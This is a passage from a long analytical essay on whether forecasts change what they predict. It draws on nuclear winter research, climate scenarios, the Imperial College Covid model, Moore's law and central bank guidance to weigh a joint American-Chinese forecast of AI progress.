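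All this supports the view that physical assessments were never purely physical. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much cooling each of its four wars would cause. It said that gaps in data and understanding prevent precise estimates of the environmental and social outcome of any particular war. Its report therefore gave governments no single agreed figure for the damage from 400 warheads.

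But human choices don't account for all the uncertainty in the findings about fire. Nobody knows how well the rubble of a modern city burns, how much of its smoke would be black carbon, or how often its fires would push smoke into the stratosphere. Decisions about buildings and targets affect all of these, but even with the buildings and targets fixed, the physical questions would still be very uncertain. Researchers can investigate these questions without a war, unlike questions about escalation. They can survey the materials in buildings, measure smoke from real fires and compare models of how plumes rise.

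The committee recommended a series of comparison projects in which different teams would give their models the same prescribed inputs. If ten climate models all start with the same smoke at the same height, any differences in their results come from the models rather than from disagreements about targeting. In the 1980s, an international study by SCOPE, a scientific committee on environmental problems, had similarly separated uncertainties inherent in studying nuclear war from limited knowledge of physical processes.

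### Emissions scenarios and how they age

Projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also separate choices from physics. Researchers construct an emissions path from assumptions about population, income, technology and policy. Climate models then calculate how the climate would respond to those emissions.

The response is that governments can use the same estimate of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide even if they disagree about future emissions. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that each additional 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would emit that much in 25 years. If governments halved annual emissions, it would take 50 years, but the estimated warming from those 1,000 billion tonnes would be the same.

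Assumptions about human choices can go out of date even when the physics does not. RCP8.5, for example, is a scenario in which greenhouse gases and other human influences add 8.5 watts of heating to each square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Researchers developed it around 2011 as a high-end case, with a large population, slow technological progress and heavy use of coal. Many later studies nevertheless described it as "business as usual", as if it were the expected future.

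Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020. They noted that RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario the same year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1 per cent and remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Both sides had a point, because a scenario can match recent emissions and still become implausible later. High greenhouse gas concentrations could also result from lower emissions if warming soils and forests released more carbon than models project.

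The IPCC's 2021 assessment considered emissions that high unlikely, given recent changes in the energy industry, but kept a successor to RCP8.5 among its scenarios. The 4.4°C estimate for the end of this century comes from that successor. The researchers who designed the newest scenarios, for the next international comparison of climate models, judged the old emissions levels implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends. Their highest scenario therefore has lower emissions.

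Some of those policies exist because governments read climate assessments. To that extent, the warnings helped make their own worst case less likely, as a self-defeating forecast does. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed, since solar panels might have become cheap anyway. A study of RCP8.5 can still be right about what such emissions would do, but presenting its result as what will happen is misleading.

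### An epidemic model with its readers inside it

Epidemic models are an intermediate case, because the spread of a disease depends on people who may read the model's results. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, a study of how to respond to Covid-19. Their model, CovidSim, simulated infections between individuals at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. The team estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything about the virus, and that moderate measures would still leave hospitals with far more critically ill patients than beds.

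Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, suggest that the Imperial paper may have altered scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. By 9 March, the British government's scientific advisers had endorsed the goal of slowing the epidemic but left open which measures to use. On 18 March, two days after first discussing the paper, they made a single recommendation, to close schools at once. A graph in the paper compared demand for critical care beds with supply, and some advisers may not have realised how large the gap was until they saw it.

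The government also abandoned its milder strategy immediately after the report came out, and within days adopted almost all the measures the Imperial team recommended. The report's direct effect on individuals is more speculative. Newspapers had covered the projections extensively, but people who kept their distance before they were ordered to could also have been reacting to the rising number of cases.

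The change in policy did not make the model wrong, because Report 9 gave separate projections for several combinations of measures. When ministers chose one combination, they chose which projection the country would come closest to. Some critics compared actual deaths with the projection for milder measures and called the model too pessimistic, but that projection was for a situation that never occurred. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think such criticism may have contributed to the government's reluctance that autumn to impose a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, which its advisers were asking for.

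Individual behaviour is harder to separate from the model. CovidSim has a parameter for how much contact people have in the community after being told to keep their distance, and a later analysis found that it was one of the three parameters that most affected the results. Its true value depends on how people interpret the rules. Someone allowed to meet one person from outside the household could see a different friend every evening or the same friend for a month. The choice depends partly on how frightened they are, and a graph of overflowing hospitals can increase that fear.

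A small difference in how people respond to a policy can determine whether an epidemic grows or shrinks. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect 2.4 others. If an order to stay apart halves people's contacts, each person infects 1.2 others and the epidemic keeps growing. If the same order, after a frightening report, cuts contacts by 60 per cent, each person infects 0.96 others and the epidemic shrinks. To predict the outcome, a modeller would therefore have to specify both the policy and how people respond to it and to the model.

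Some modellers have tried to include this response. But people grow tired of restrictions and change their minds about whom to trust, so an estimate made in March may no longer hold in October. In this respect, Report 9 resembles an AI forecast more than a climate projection does, although the Imperial team could still draw on the biology of the virus, which did not depend on the report's readers.

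### Checking the physics separately

The view that physical assessments and AI forecasts differ only in degree is correct about their inputs but less convincing about how those inputs produce outcomes. The outcome can be written as g(x), where x is what people choose and g is how the world responds. A warning about nuclear winter or climate change can alter x but not g. In the epidemic, the contact rate is part of g, so a warning can alter g too, unless the modeller manages to separate out the contact rate and treat it as another choice.

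Scientists can test g even when they have guessed x badly. Hausfather and three colleagues did this in 2019 for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. The climatologist James Hansen's best-known projection, from 1988, predicted too much warming largely because it assumed more methane and more of the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans than people actually emitted.

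Nobody can check nuclear winter so directly, because the long-term effects of nuclear war are not open to experiment, "at least not more than once", as Sagan remarked. Researchers have instead tested parts of the theory, which predicts that smoke from burning cities would cool the ground. In 1950, smoke from a forest fire in western Canada spread across the continent and lowered temperatures in Washington by an estimated several degrees. In 1985, scientists measured the smoke from a deliberate burn of 1,600 acres in Ontario.

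The atmospheric nuclear tests that ended in 1963 were an apparent counterexample, since they had released hundreds of megatons with no detectable effect on the climate. Sagan explained that those explosions took place over many years, in deserts, on coral atolls and in other empty places, where they started no fires. This explanation is plausible, and both superpowers could check the facts it depends on. Sagan also thanked Soviet colleagues for organising their own calculations, which pointed to the same danger.

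For AI to have a comparable step, experts would need to name an input that governments control and can measure, such as the computing power for a training run, and state what follows from it. That relationship would have to hold after publication, and it would not if companies responded by switching methods or by training their systems for the benchmark the forecast used.

Experts would also need to test parts of the relationship before the outcome that worries them occurs, and the tests would have to be relevant to that outcome. Researchers can learn about burning cities by measuring forest fires because soot absorbs light in both. It is less clear that they can learn much from experiments on today's AI systems about systems able to run a research laboratory by themselves. The relationship might change at the point where governments most want to rely on it. Climate models have a milder version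 of this problem with conditions outside recorded experience, such as the sudden cooling after a large war.

Finally, each side would need to be able to repeat the other's work. American and Soviet scientists could study the same volcanoes and run their own models of the same atmosphere without revealing weapon designs. Repeating an AI experiment may require training methods that a company or government wants to keep secret. How much of AI progress can meet these conditions depends partly on technical facts and partly on what rivals are willing to show each other.

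## The case that a forecast's influence on its readers can be useful

Physical scientists try to keep their readers' decisions out of their results, but a third view of joint AI forecasts is that influencing those decisions is the reason to publish. Forecasts have been used this way before. Chipmakers treated a forecast as a shared plan, central banks announce figures they try to bring about, and people who issue warnings usually hope the warnings won't come true.

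### Moore's law as a shared plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, wrote a magazine article arguing that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that he plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least to make. The number had been doubling every year, and he extended that trend ten years, from about 64 components to about 65,000. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, he said he'd had no real feeling for how precise the projection was, and that his argument had not depended on its precision.

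By 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, within a factor of two of the forecast. Moore then predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years. He later said he doubted anybody was planning a business around the prediction at that point, according to Mollick's (2006) history of the law.

By 1997 Moore was calling his law a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and so put in the effort. They also had to coordinate, because a new generation of chips needs machines, materials and design tools that come from many suppliers, take years to develop and have to work together. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it is ready two years before the others, and it misses the generation if it is two years late.

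In 1993 the American industry's trade association published a roadmap that set out what each part of the industry would need to achieve and when. Five years later it brought in partners from Europe, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere. The international roadmap's tables used red to mark requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, so researchers could see where the plan would fail without new ideas.

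It is hard to say how much of the progress the forecast caused. Mollick argues that the law looks so accurate partly because people kept revising it. In 1977 Moore's colleague Robert Noyce popularised it with a graph that left out the chips of 1965 to 1968, which would have fallen below the line. The density of memory chips later doubled about every 26 months, and people afterwards adopted roughly that pace as Moore's law. Mollick also thinks foreign competition played a critical role in keeping up the pace. Chips might therefore have improved quickly without the forecast, although suppliers would have found it harder to be ready at the same time.

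Moore's comments about that competition count against the hope that a joint forecast would calm a rivalry. He called the law "the best thing I ever did to the Japanese semiconductor industry". Once Japanese companies saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, they knew where the industry was going and became formidable competitors. The forecast gave rivals stable, shared expectations, which they used to race more effectively.

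Belief in the curve could not keep it going forever. By the early 2000s transistors were so small that they leaked current, and shrinking them further no longer made them both faster and more efficient. The industry had hoped to have extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns, as early as 2004, but was still waiting for it in 2015. By then, IEEE Spectrum reported, the cost of each square centimetre of finished silicon had been rising by about 10 per cent a year for a decade, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25 per cent a year. Each transistor therefore still became about 17 per cent cheaper every year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825), but further increases in printing costs could have wiped out that saving.

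According to Futurism's *The Semiconductor Industry Is Anticipating The End of Moore's Law*, the roadmap's organisers decided in 2014 that the next edition would no longer follow Moore's law. That edition was the last. HPCwire reported that the edition predicted transistor shrinking would reach an economic limit in 2021, though its editors insisted that Moore's law would survive in some form. A shared forecast had helped the industry spend money and effort at the right time, but it could not ensure that a technique would work or stay affordable.

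### Forecasts from someone who can act on them

Inflation depends partly on what people expect it to be. If workers expect prices to rise by 5 per cent, they ask for 5 per cent more pay, and their employers raise prices to cover it. A central bank that announces a target of 2 per cent can interrupt this because it can raise interest rates if inflation goes higher. A university economist could publish the same figure with better reasoning and have almost no effect on wages.

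Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, suggests that central banks may have a licence, or even a mandate, to make predictions in order to anchor inflation expectations. Scientists have no such licence on the view he describes.

When a central bank talks about its own future policy, people need to know whether it is predicting or promising. In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago named the two kinds of guidance. "Delphic" guidance, after the Greek oracle, is a forecast of the economy and of the policy the bank will probably choose. "Odyssean" guidance commits the bank to a policy even if it later wants to do something else, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens.

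The same statement can have opposite effects depending on whether people take it as a forecast or a promise. In August 2011 the Federal Reserve said that economic conditions would probably justify exceptionally low interest rates until at least mid-2013. A company that took this as a forecast of two more bad years might put off building a factory, while one that took it as a promise of cheap loans, even if the economy recovered early, might start building.

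Promises are more powerful but harder to believe, because everyone can see in advance that the bank will have a reason to break its word and raise rates once the economy recovers and inflation picks up. This resembles the commitment problem between states, although a central bank has some advantages. It makes similar promises year after year, so it has a reputation to protect, and the law usually shields it from politicians who want a different policy.

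In the summer of 2012, investors who feared the euro would break up were selling Spanish and Italian government bonds. This pushed up both countries' borrowing costs and made a break-up more likely. Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to save the currency. That September the bank announced a bond-buying programme, and borrowing costs fell even though it never bought any bonds under the programme. Investors had good reason to believe Draghi, because the bank could create as many euros as it needed and would have suffered badly if the currency had collapsed.

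### Warnings that succeed by proving false

The philosopher Stefan Schubert uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and the year 2000 bug. He thinks the bias arises partly because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction, in his sense, is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts.

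A warning and a prediction can differ a great deal. Suppose experts put the chance of an AI disaster at 60 per cent if governments do nothing and 10 per cent if they act, and think there is a 70 per cent chance that they will act. The warning is 60 per cent, but the prediction is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 per cent. If the experts publish the 60 per cent figure as though it were a prediction, and the alarm raises the chance of action to 90 per cent, the true risk falls from 25 per cent to 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 per cent. The published figure is then four times the true risk, but publishing it has made a disaster less likely.

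Schubert points out that an honest, conditional warning may be less effective than a flat prediction of disaster. "There will be a disaster if nobody acts" is not very frightening when everyone knows that somebody will act. The flat prediction gets more attention, which he suggests could be why people make such predictions.

The evidence for the bias is mostly anecdotal. A list of disasters that people foresaw and avoided leaves out the collapse of major fisheries and the Second World War, which many people also foresaw. Nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of warnings and checked how they turned out. Schubert claims only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens, and he thinks sleepwalking is more likely when people notice the danger late or lack the means to stop it.

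The year 2000 bug was an unusually favourable case. Everyone knew the date of the danger, and a company that repaired its computers benefited even if its competitors did not. By contrast, a government that limits its AI companies may gain little if its rival carries on. A warning could frighten both governments without giving either a safe way to act alone.

### Influence that outruns quality

Van Basshuysen does not think performative power, a forecast's capacity to change events, is bad in itself. The danger is that a forecast may have more influence than its quality justifies. He calls it a "monopoly" when one poor forecast or finding becomes very influential, perhaps because its creators work at a famous university or have friends in government. A "tyranny of the majority" arises when many similar findings, none very influential alone, together drown out better work.

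Van Basshuysen's main example combines the two. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies tended to shrink when public debt exceeded 90 per cent of national income. Politicians in many countries used this finding to justify spending cuts after the financial crisis, and several other groups of economists published results that seemed to confirm it. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two co-authors showed that the original paper contained a spreadsheet error and several methodological flaws. Van Basshuysen says only that the finding may have been among the causes of the cuts, since some governments might have made them anyway.

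Reducing such concentrations of power could increase forecasts' influence on people. If nearly every forecaster plays down a risk, people will carry on as before, and they might react strongly if a better forecast finally reached them. Van Basshuysen accepts that an exaggerated warning can sometimes do more good than an accurate one, because people are slow to respond. But he regards such successes as flukes, and expects better decisions on average when better forecasts have more influence.

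A joint American-Chinese forecast would have a high risk of becoming a monopoly. Much of its influence would come from the two governments' endorsement, which they might give for diplomatic reasons. Agreement between the two countries' experts would also look like strong confirmation, even if both groups had relied on the same benchmark scores or the same company's data. An outsider who found an error might have trouble getting people to listen, because correcting it could disrupt a treaty.

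Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams challenge the assumptions of influential AI forecasts, and they value structured disagreement above consensus. A joint report could follow this advice by publishing the full range of estimates and the minority's reasons. That would improve the forecast but make it less useful as a shared basis for planning, since each government could plan around whichever estimate it liked. The two sides might do better to agree on a few robust claims and leave the date of artificial general intelligence in dispute.

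Van Basshuysen holds scientists responsible for the quality of their forecasts and for foreseeable harmful effects. He assigns responsibility for a forecast's power more widely, to universities, journals, the press and political institutions, because scientists often cannot control who listens to them. In a joint forecast, the two governments would deliberately supply much of that power, so they would bear more of the responsibility if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

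### Whether forecasters may aim at an effect

Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggested that a pandemic model could be successful because it changed the course of the pandemic, even if this made its predictions less accurate. In 2022 the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard responded that changing people's behaviour is "never a legitimate purpose for a model".

The objection is that governments need models to weigh a policy's benefits against its drawbacks. A government considering a limit on AI wants to know whether avoiding the harm is worth the medicines and economic growth it might give up. If experts have inflated their estimate of the harm because they favour the limit, they have built their answer into the comparison. Winsberg calls this "unacceptably circular", and thinks it threatens the credibility of science and the public's right to policies that reflect its values.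 The experts would also be misleading themselves, because without an honest estimate they can't know whether the outcome they are pushing for is the best one.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues had ruled out much of this. They thought people could credit a model afterwards for its good effects, but that modellers should not design or choose one to produce those effects. Ortmann finds this unworkable because a purpose concerns the future, so nobody can adopt one after the event. He also thinks a scientist who expects a forecast to change behaviour but pretends otherwise is misleading people too.

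*Austinian model evaluation* (van Basshuysen 2023) later replied that Winsberg and Harvard should have objected to deception. Economists design radio-frequency auctions and systems for matching organ donors with patients in order to change how people behave. Governments ask them to, and nobody is deceived. Similarly, a modeller might publish an accurate estimate of the risk of catching a disease, hoping that more people will get vaccinated. The estimate helps each reader decide, whatever the modeller hopes. If the modeller exaggerates the risk to persuade more people, the modeller's values replace the readers' own.

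This seems right for forecasts with a single honest answer. Experts may study the dangers of an AI race because they want governments to take them seriously, and may present their results clearly and at a useful moment, but they must not change the results. By this standard, they may publish the 60 per cent warning in the earlier example if they say that it assumes governments do nothing, but not if they present it as what they expect.

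Ortmann discusses a harder case, in which a model is already influencing what it describes. Many researchers treat climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which every country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If governments conclude that cutting emissions is pointless, they will not cut them, and the model will appear correct. Researchers can keep using the model, say nothing, or replace it with another, such as one that includes the savings from cheaper energy. Ortmann argues that researchers must choose one of these options and that each affects the outcome, so they can be justified in choosing partly for its effects, even if they cannot ask everyone concerned.

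Claims that an AI race is inevitable could work in the same way, since a government that believes its rival will never slow down has less reason to offer to slow down itself. But Ortmann's argument shows only that researchers cannot avoid influencing events, not that they may prefer the more hopeful model when the evidence favours the other. He thinks the evidence does not decide between the climate models, and researchers who used his argument for AI would need to show the same there. They could also disclose the influence and let governments judge, although Ortmann doubts that a short summary for policymakers always has room for this.

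### Whether rival states could use these methods

The chip companies competed fiercely, but all of them wanted better chips, and a company that fell behind the roadmap lost sales, so nobody had to enforce it. A forecast of rapid AI progress could come true in the same way. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. Scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, may do so too.

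A forecast that both countries will respect a limit is much less stable. If one complies, the other may gain by breaking the limit, so believing the forecast makes cheating look more profitable. The exception is the middle range of harm in Roussel and colleagues' model, where each country will pause if it trusts the other to pause. In that range, a joint forecast that both would pause could give each a reason to do so.

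In that middle range, however, a forecast that both countries would race could also come true, so the experts could not choose which forecast to publish on accuracy alone. Winsberg and Harvard's objection is strongest here, because the experts would in effect be choosing a policy for two countries while appearing to report a fact. The experts could instead describe both possibilities and leave the governments to announce which one they intend to bring about.

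Such an announcement could work as a central bank's does only if the governments were able to carry it out. Each can require licences for large training runs, restrict the sale of advanced chips, or cut off public money, while a panel of experts would have none of these powers. These tools are cruder than an interest rate, since companies may find ways to do more with less computing power, and neither government can use them on the other's companies without that government's help.

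A government that promised to hold back its AI companies would also have less incentive to keep its word than Draghi had. He promised something his bank wanted to do anyway, whereas the government would be most tempted to break its promise when it was about to pull ahead. Its rival would want to inspect data centres before relying on the promise.

A forecast's credibility can also conflict with its impartiality. People believe a central bank's forecast partly because the bank can influence the result. For AI, Sarma and colleagues instead recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. If American officials helped to write a prediction that American progress would be slow, Chinese readers could not tell whether it reflected evidence, a policy of restraint or an attempt to make them relax. It would help if independent experts published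 the forecast and governments published any promises in separate documents under their own names.

A roadmap for controlling AI might suit rival states better than one for building it. Experts from both countries could list the safeguards that laboratories will need before they let AI systems run research unsupervised, estimate when each safeguard will be needed, and mark in red the ones nobody knows how to build. A government that developed a reliable way to detect deception by its own AI would benefit even if its rival cheated on everything else, so this plan would depend less on trust. But companies may also sell an AI system more widely once they can control it, and a government that solved one of these unsolved problems first might keep the solution secret.

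## What the nuclear winter findings changed in Washington and Moscow

Some people, including Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, have credited nuclear winter research with making American and Soviet leaders more willing to give up weapons. The two countries began destroying missiles less than five years after scientists announced the findings.

But a finding can anchor expectations only if each government believes it and thinks its rival does too. There is plenty of evidence about what leaders said about nuclear winter, but much less about what they believed or whether the findings changed their plans.

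### Sagan's argument against a first strike

Much of Sagan's 1983 article in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal with many readers in government, is about strategy. He argued mainly against the first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. He estimated that a convincing first strike on land targets would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, and he put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000. By these estimates, an attacker would ruin itself even if the victim never fired back.

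This could deter an attack only if both sides knew about it. Sagan said that a "Doomsday Machine", a device that destroys everybody if war breaks out, is useless if the adversary has never heard of it. He expected both sides to know about this danger, because well-known scientists in both countries had studied the question and seemed to agree. He also hoped that leaders who feared a first strike less would trust each other slightly more.

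Sagan wanted to reduce the world's arsenals by more than 90 per cent. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meant for use against each other's homelands. A 90 per cent cut would have left 1,800, still near the top of his estimated range for the nuclear winter threshold, so he thought further cuts might follow.

The threshold was probably the weakest part of the argument. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment that the agency released in 2010, objected that there was no number of warheads at which a nuclear winter would suddenly begin. The cooling would worsen gradually with the mass of smoke, which would depend on the targets, the weather and the season. Sagan himself had called the threshold crude and advised governments to stay below the bottom of the range.

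Sagan also saw that people could use the findings to argue for new weapons. Small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding would start few fires, so a country could launch thousands of them without wrecking the climate. Sagan opposed them because this would make a first strike safer for the attacker. He also disliked missile defence, because a system that stopped 95 per cent of 18,000 warheads would still let 900 through.

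### Soviet models and scientific exchanges

Soviet scientists quickly produced their own results. According to the CIA, the leading researcher was Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician who had switched to climate research on orders in 1976. From 1978 he made several visits to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado under a 1972 exchange agreement. He brought home an American climate model and simplified it to run on Soviet computers. One simulated year took 40 hours on the machine he used in Moscow and would have taken about eight minutes on an American Cray-1.

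Soviet scientists attended a review of the TTAPS study near Boston in April 1983. By August, Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov had a report ready in English for a conference in Sicily. They were the first to test the idea in a three-dimensional model, and in 1984 they added smoke that moved with the winds. The CIA considered both steps modest advances.

Their inputs were much less impressive. They used the equivalent of about 700 million tons of smoke, while TTAPS estimated 100 to 300 million. They also assumed that smoke and dust together would absorb all the sunlight, though 50 to 70 per cent would have been more reasonable. Their model cooled the United States by about 40°C, while other studies that allowed for the oceans found a drop of around 10°C.

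Western newspapers and scientists often cited this Soviet work as independent confirmation of the American findings. Because the model and most of the data were American, the CIA called it replication, and the agreement between the Soviet and American results was weaker evidence than it looked.

Soviet and American scientists also talked to one another. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) describes a group that members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences formed in 1983 under Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president. Von Hippel, a physicist, was at the time chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned against the arms race since 1945. Velikhov's group first wrote to the federation about missile defence. American physicists had persuaded Soviet physicists in the 1960s that it would not work, and after President Reagan proposed a new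 system in March 1983, the group wanted to know whether the Americans had changed their minds. The scientists were already talking when they took up nuclear winter. Sergei Kapitsa, one of Velikhov's deputies, discussed it on American television from Moscow that autumn.

### Reagan and the Pentagon respond

On 11 February 1985 Reagan told an interviewer that many reputable scientists believed nobody would win a nuclear war, because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". He then mentioned nuclear winter by name, in a clip included in Retro Report's documentary history of the subject. According to the National Security Archive, he also called a nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

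Reagan seems to have taken the danger fairly seriously, but it did not lead him to a new policy. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory notes that he used nuclear winter to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan to shoot down missiles in flight. He had announced it seven months before Sagan and his colleagues made their findings public.

Congress had ordered the Pentagon to explain what the findings meant for its weapons, arms control policy and civil defence. The secretary of defense replied in March with *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted that smoke from a major war might cool at least the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, but he had very little confidence in anyone's ability to predict by how much. His scientific advisers thought the evidence was consistent with anything from no lasting effect to months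 of freezing.

Weinberger concluded that existing policy was "fundamentally sound". He argued that new missiles were more accurate and could carry smaller warheads, which would start fewer fires, and that even a single layer of missile defence might protect the climate better than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon. These were new justifications for existing programmes, which he acknowledged had begun before anyone was investigating the effects on climate.

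Weinberger rejected the idea that fear of a nuclear winter alone would deter the Soviet Union. Washington could not be sure what Soviet leaders believed about the climate, or learn before a crisis how that belief would affect them. He still thought all the nuclear powers should share one understanding of the danger. He complained that Soviet scientists made this harder by repeatedly ignoring an American request for data from large fires and from their nuclear tests before 1963.

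Congress was not satisfied and asked for the report to be redone in 1986. That March, its auditors at the GAO called nuclear winter plausible but full of uncertainties, some of which research could not resolve because they concerned how countries would fight. Congress also required the government by law to hold talks with the Soviet Union on joint studies of the climatic and biological effects of nuclear war.

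The CIA had already predicted that Moscow would probably refuse joint research. Soviet officials had exaggerated the finding and said publicly that the question was settled, so they had less reason to join a study that might have forced their scientists to accept a much milder result.

### Gorbachev and the scientists who advised him

Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985, the same month as Weinberger's report. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, he said that Russian and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and that this knowledge had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. No other leader with the power to cut an arsenal has given the findings as much credit.

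Gorbachev was speaking about 15 years after the events, explaining why he had made the decisions that won him the Nobel Peace Prize. He may well have been sincere, but he also had an economy that could not afford the arms race, and in 1986 the Chernobyl disaster showed him what a single reactor accident could do. His recollection is not enough to determine how much each of these influences mattered.

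The findings could plausibly have reached Gorbachev through Velikhov, the main promoter of nuclear winter research in Moscow. Von Hippel learned later that Velikhov had belonged to Gorbachev's circle of advisers. But von Hippel gives nuclear winter only a small part in his account of what those advisers achieved. He says much more about whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified and whether missile defence would work.

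In July 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. One of the Reagan administration's objections was that nobody could verify such a ban. A year later von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording from a seismic station in Norway. The station had detected a half-kiloton chemical explosion at the main Soviet test site, about 4,000 kilometres away, while an earthquake was shaking its instruments. That same month an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up its own seismometers near the site. Many members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, disliked the idea. When Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov told him that the Americans were already there.

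Velikhov's group advised Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures would defeat an American missile defence system and that copying it would waste money. In September 1985 Gorbachev called such defences "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years his government wound down most of its own programmes. Early in 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to SDI. Gorbachev agreed, and that December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated 2,611 missiles.

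Von Hippel belonged to this network and could easily overrate its influence, but his account links particular advice to particular decisions. Nobody has linked the nuclear winter findings to decisions as clearly. Technical knowledge seems to have helped most when it answered a practical question, such as whether one side could detect the other's tests. Anyone planning joint work on AI might therefore learn more from the work on seismic monitoring than from the climate modeling.

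### What the CIA expected

In December 1984 the CIA predicted that nuclear winter research alone would not change Soviet nuclear weapons policy. The agency reasoned that the evidence was not yet convincing and that Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States had changed its own weapons programmes in response.

Three months later Weinberger made nearly the same complaint about the Soviet Union. He wrote that if Soviet leaders thought the findings should affect their strategy, they had hidden it. Each government looked at the other's weapons for proof that the other took the danger seriously, and neither found any.

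Lack of information was probably not the main obstacle. Velikhov said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former head of the general staff. The CIA believed Soviet leaders had essentially the same scientific basis for understanding the problem as American leaders. If so, the two governments had the same finding for at least a year without shared expectations about how either would act on it.

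The CIA also reported a wide gap between what Soviet scientists said in public and in private. Aleksandrov warned publicly that a war of even 100 megatons would end the human race or reduce it to worse than prehistoric conditions, but Soviet scientists admitted privately that errors had made their results too severe. Some of their colleagues were also uneasy, including Kirill Kondratyev, a Soviet specialist on atmospheric particles, who suggested that Aleksandrov's conclusions went far beyond what such limited work could support.

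The CIA thought all this was mainly meant to persuade Western scientists, and through them Western voters, to oppose new American weapons. Leon Gouré, a political scientist, told Congress much the same, and said there was no public indication that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet strategy or civil defence.

In theory, nuclear winter threatened the Soviet Union more than the United States. Winds would carry smoke from America and Europe to Soviet territory faster than they would carry Soviet smoke to America. Soviet farming was also concentrated in fewer areas and relied on a narrower range of crops. But Soviet strategy called for massive early strikes, which would be suicidal if the findings were correct. The CIA expected Soviet officials to respond to this contradiction by demanding a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet. If the officials did accept the findings,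 they might rely more on conventional forces or even on biological weapons.

This assessment warrants caution. American intelligence agencies wrote it about an enemy while their own government was building up its arsenal and had little wish to hear that the enemy was sincere. The agencies admitted that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought, and they acknowledged in a footnote that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet research original. The released copy also omits eight pages.

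The CIA was describing a leadership that was about to change. It treated Velikhov as the manager of a propaganda campaign, which he may have been, but he was also advising the next leader. The agency's prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because governments almost never change nuclear policy "solely" because of one line of research.

### How hawks and doves read the findings

American strategists mostly took nuclear winter as support for what they already wanted. Rueter and Kalil's 1991 review of the debate, *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that both hawks and doves had responded ideologically. Hawks used the findings to argue for limited nuclear strikes, newer weapons that would do less environmental damage, and missile defence. Doves used them to argue for arms control, complete disarmament, or relying only on the threat of mutual destruction. Rueter and Kalil thought a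 third group, the "pragmatic Center", had been more flexible.

The argument that a common harm widens the range of deals both sides would accept holds only if neither side thinks it can avoid the harm. The hawks proposed to avoid it by using smaller, more accurate warheads that would burn fewer cities. A government that believed this would work could accept all the science and still feel no pressure to make concessions.

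Many strategists did not respond. Rueter and Kalil list several notable books on nuclear strategy and defence from 1989 and 1990 that never discuss nuclear winter. One is Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon.

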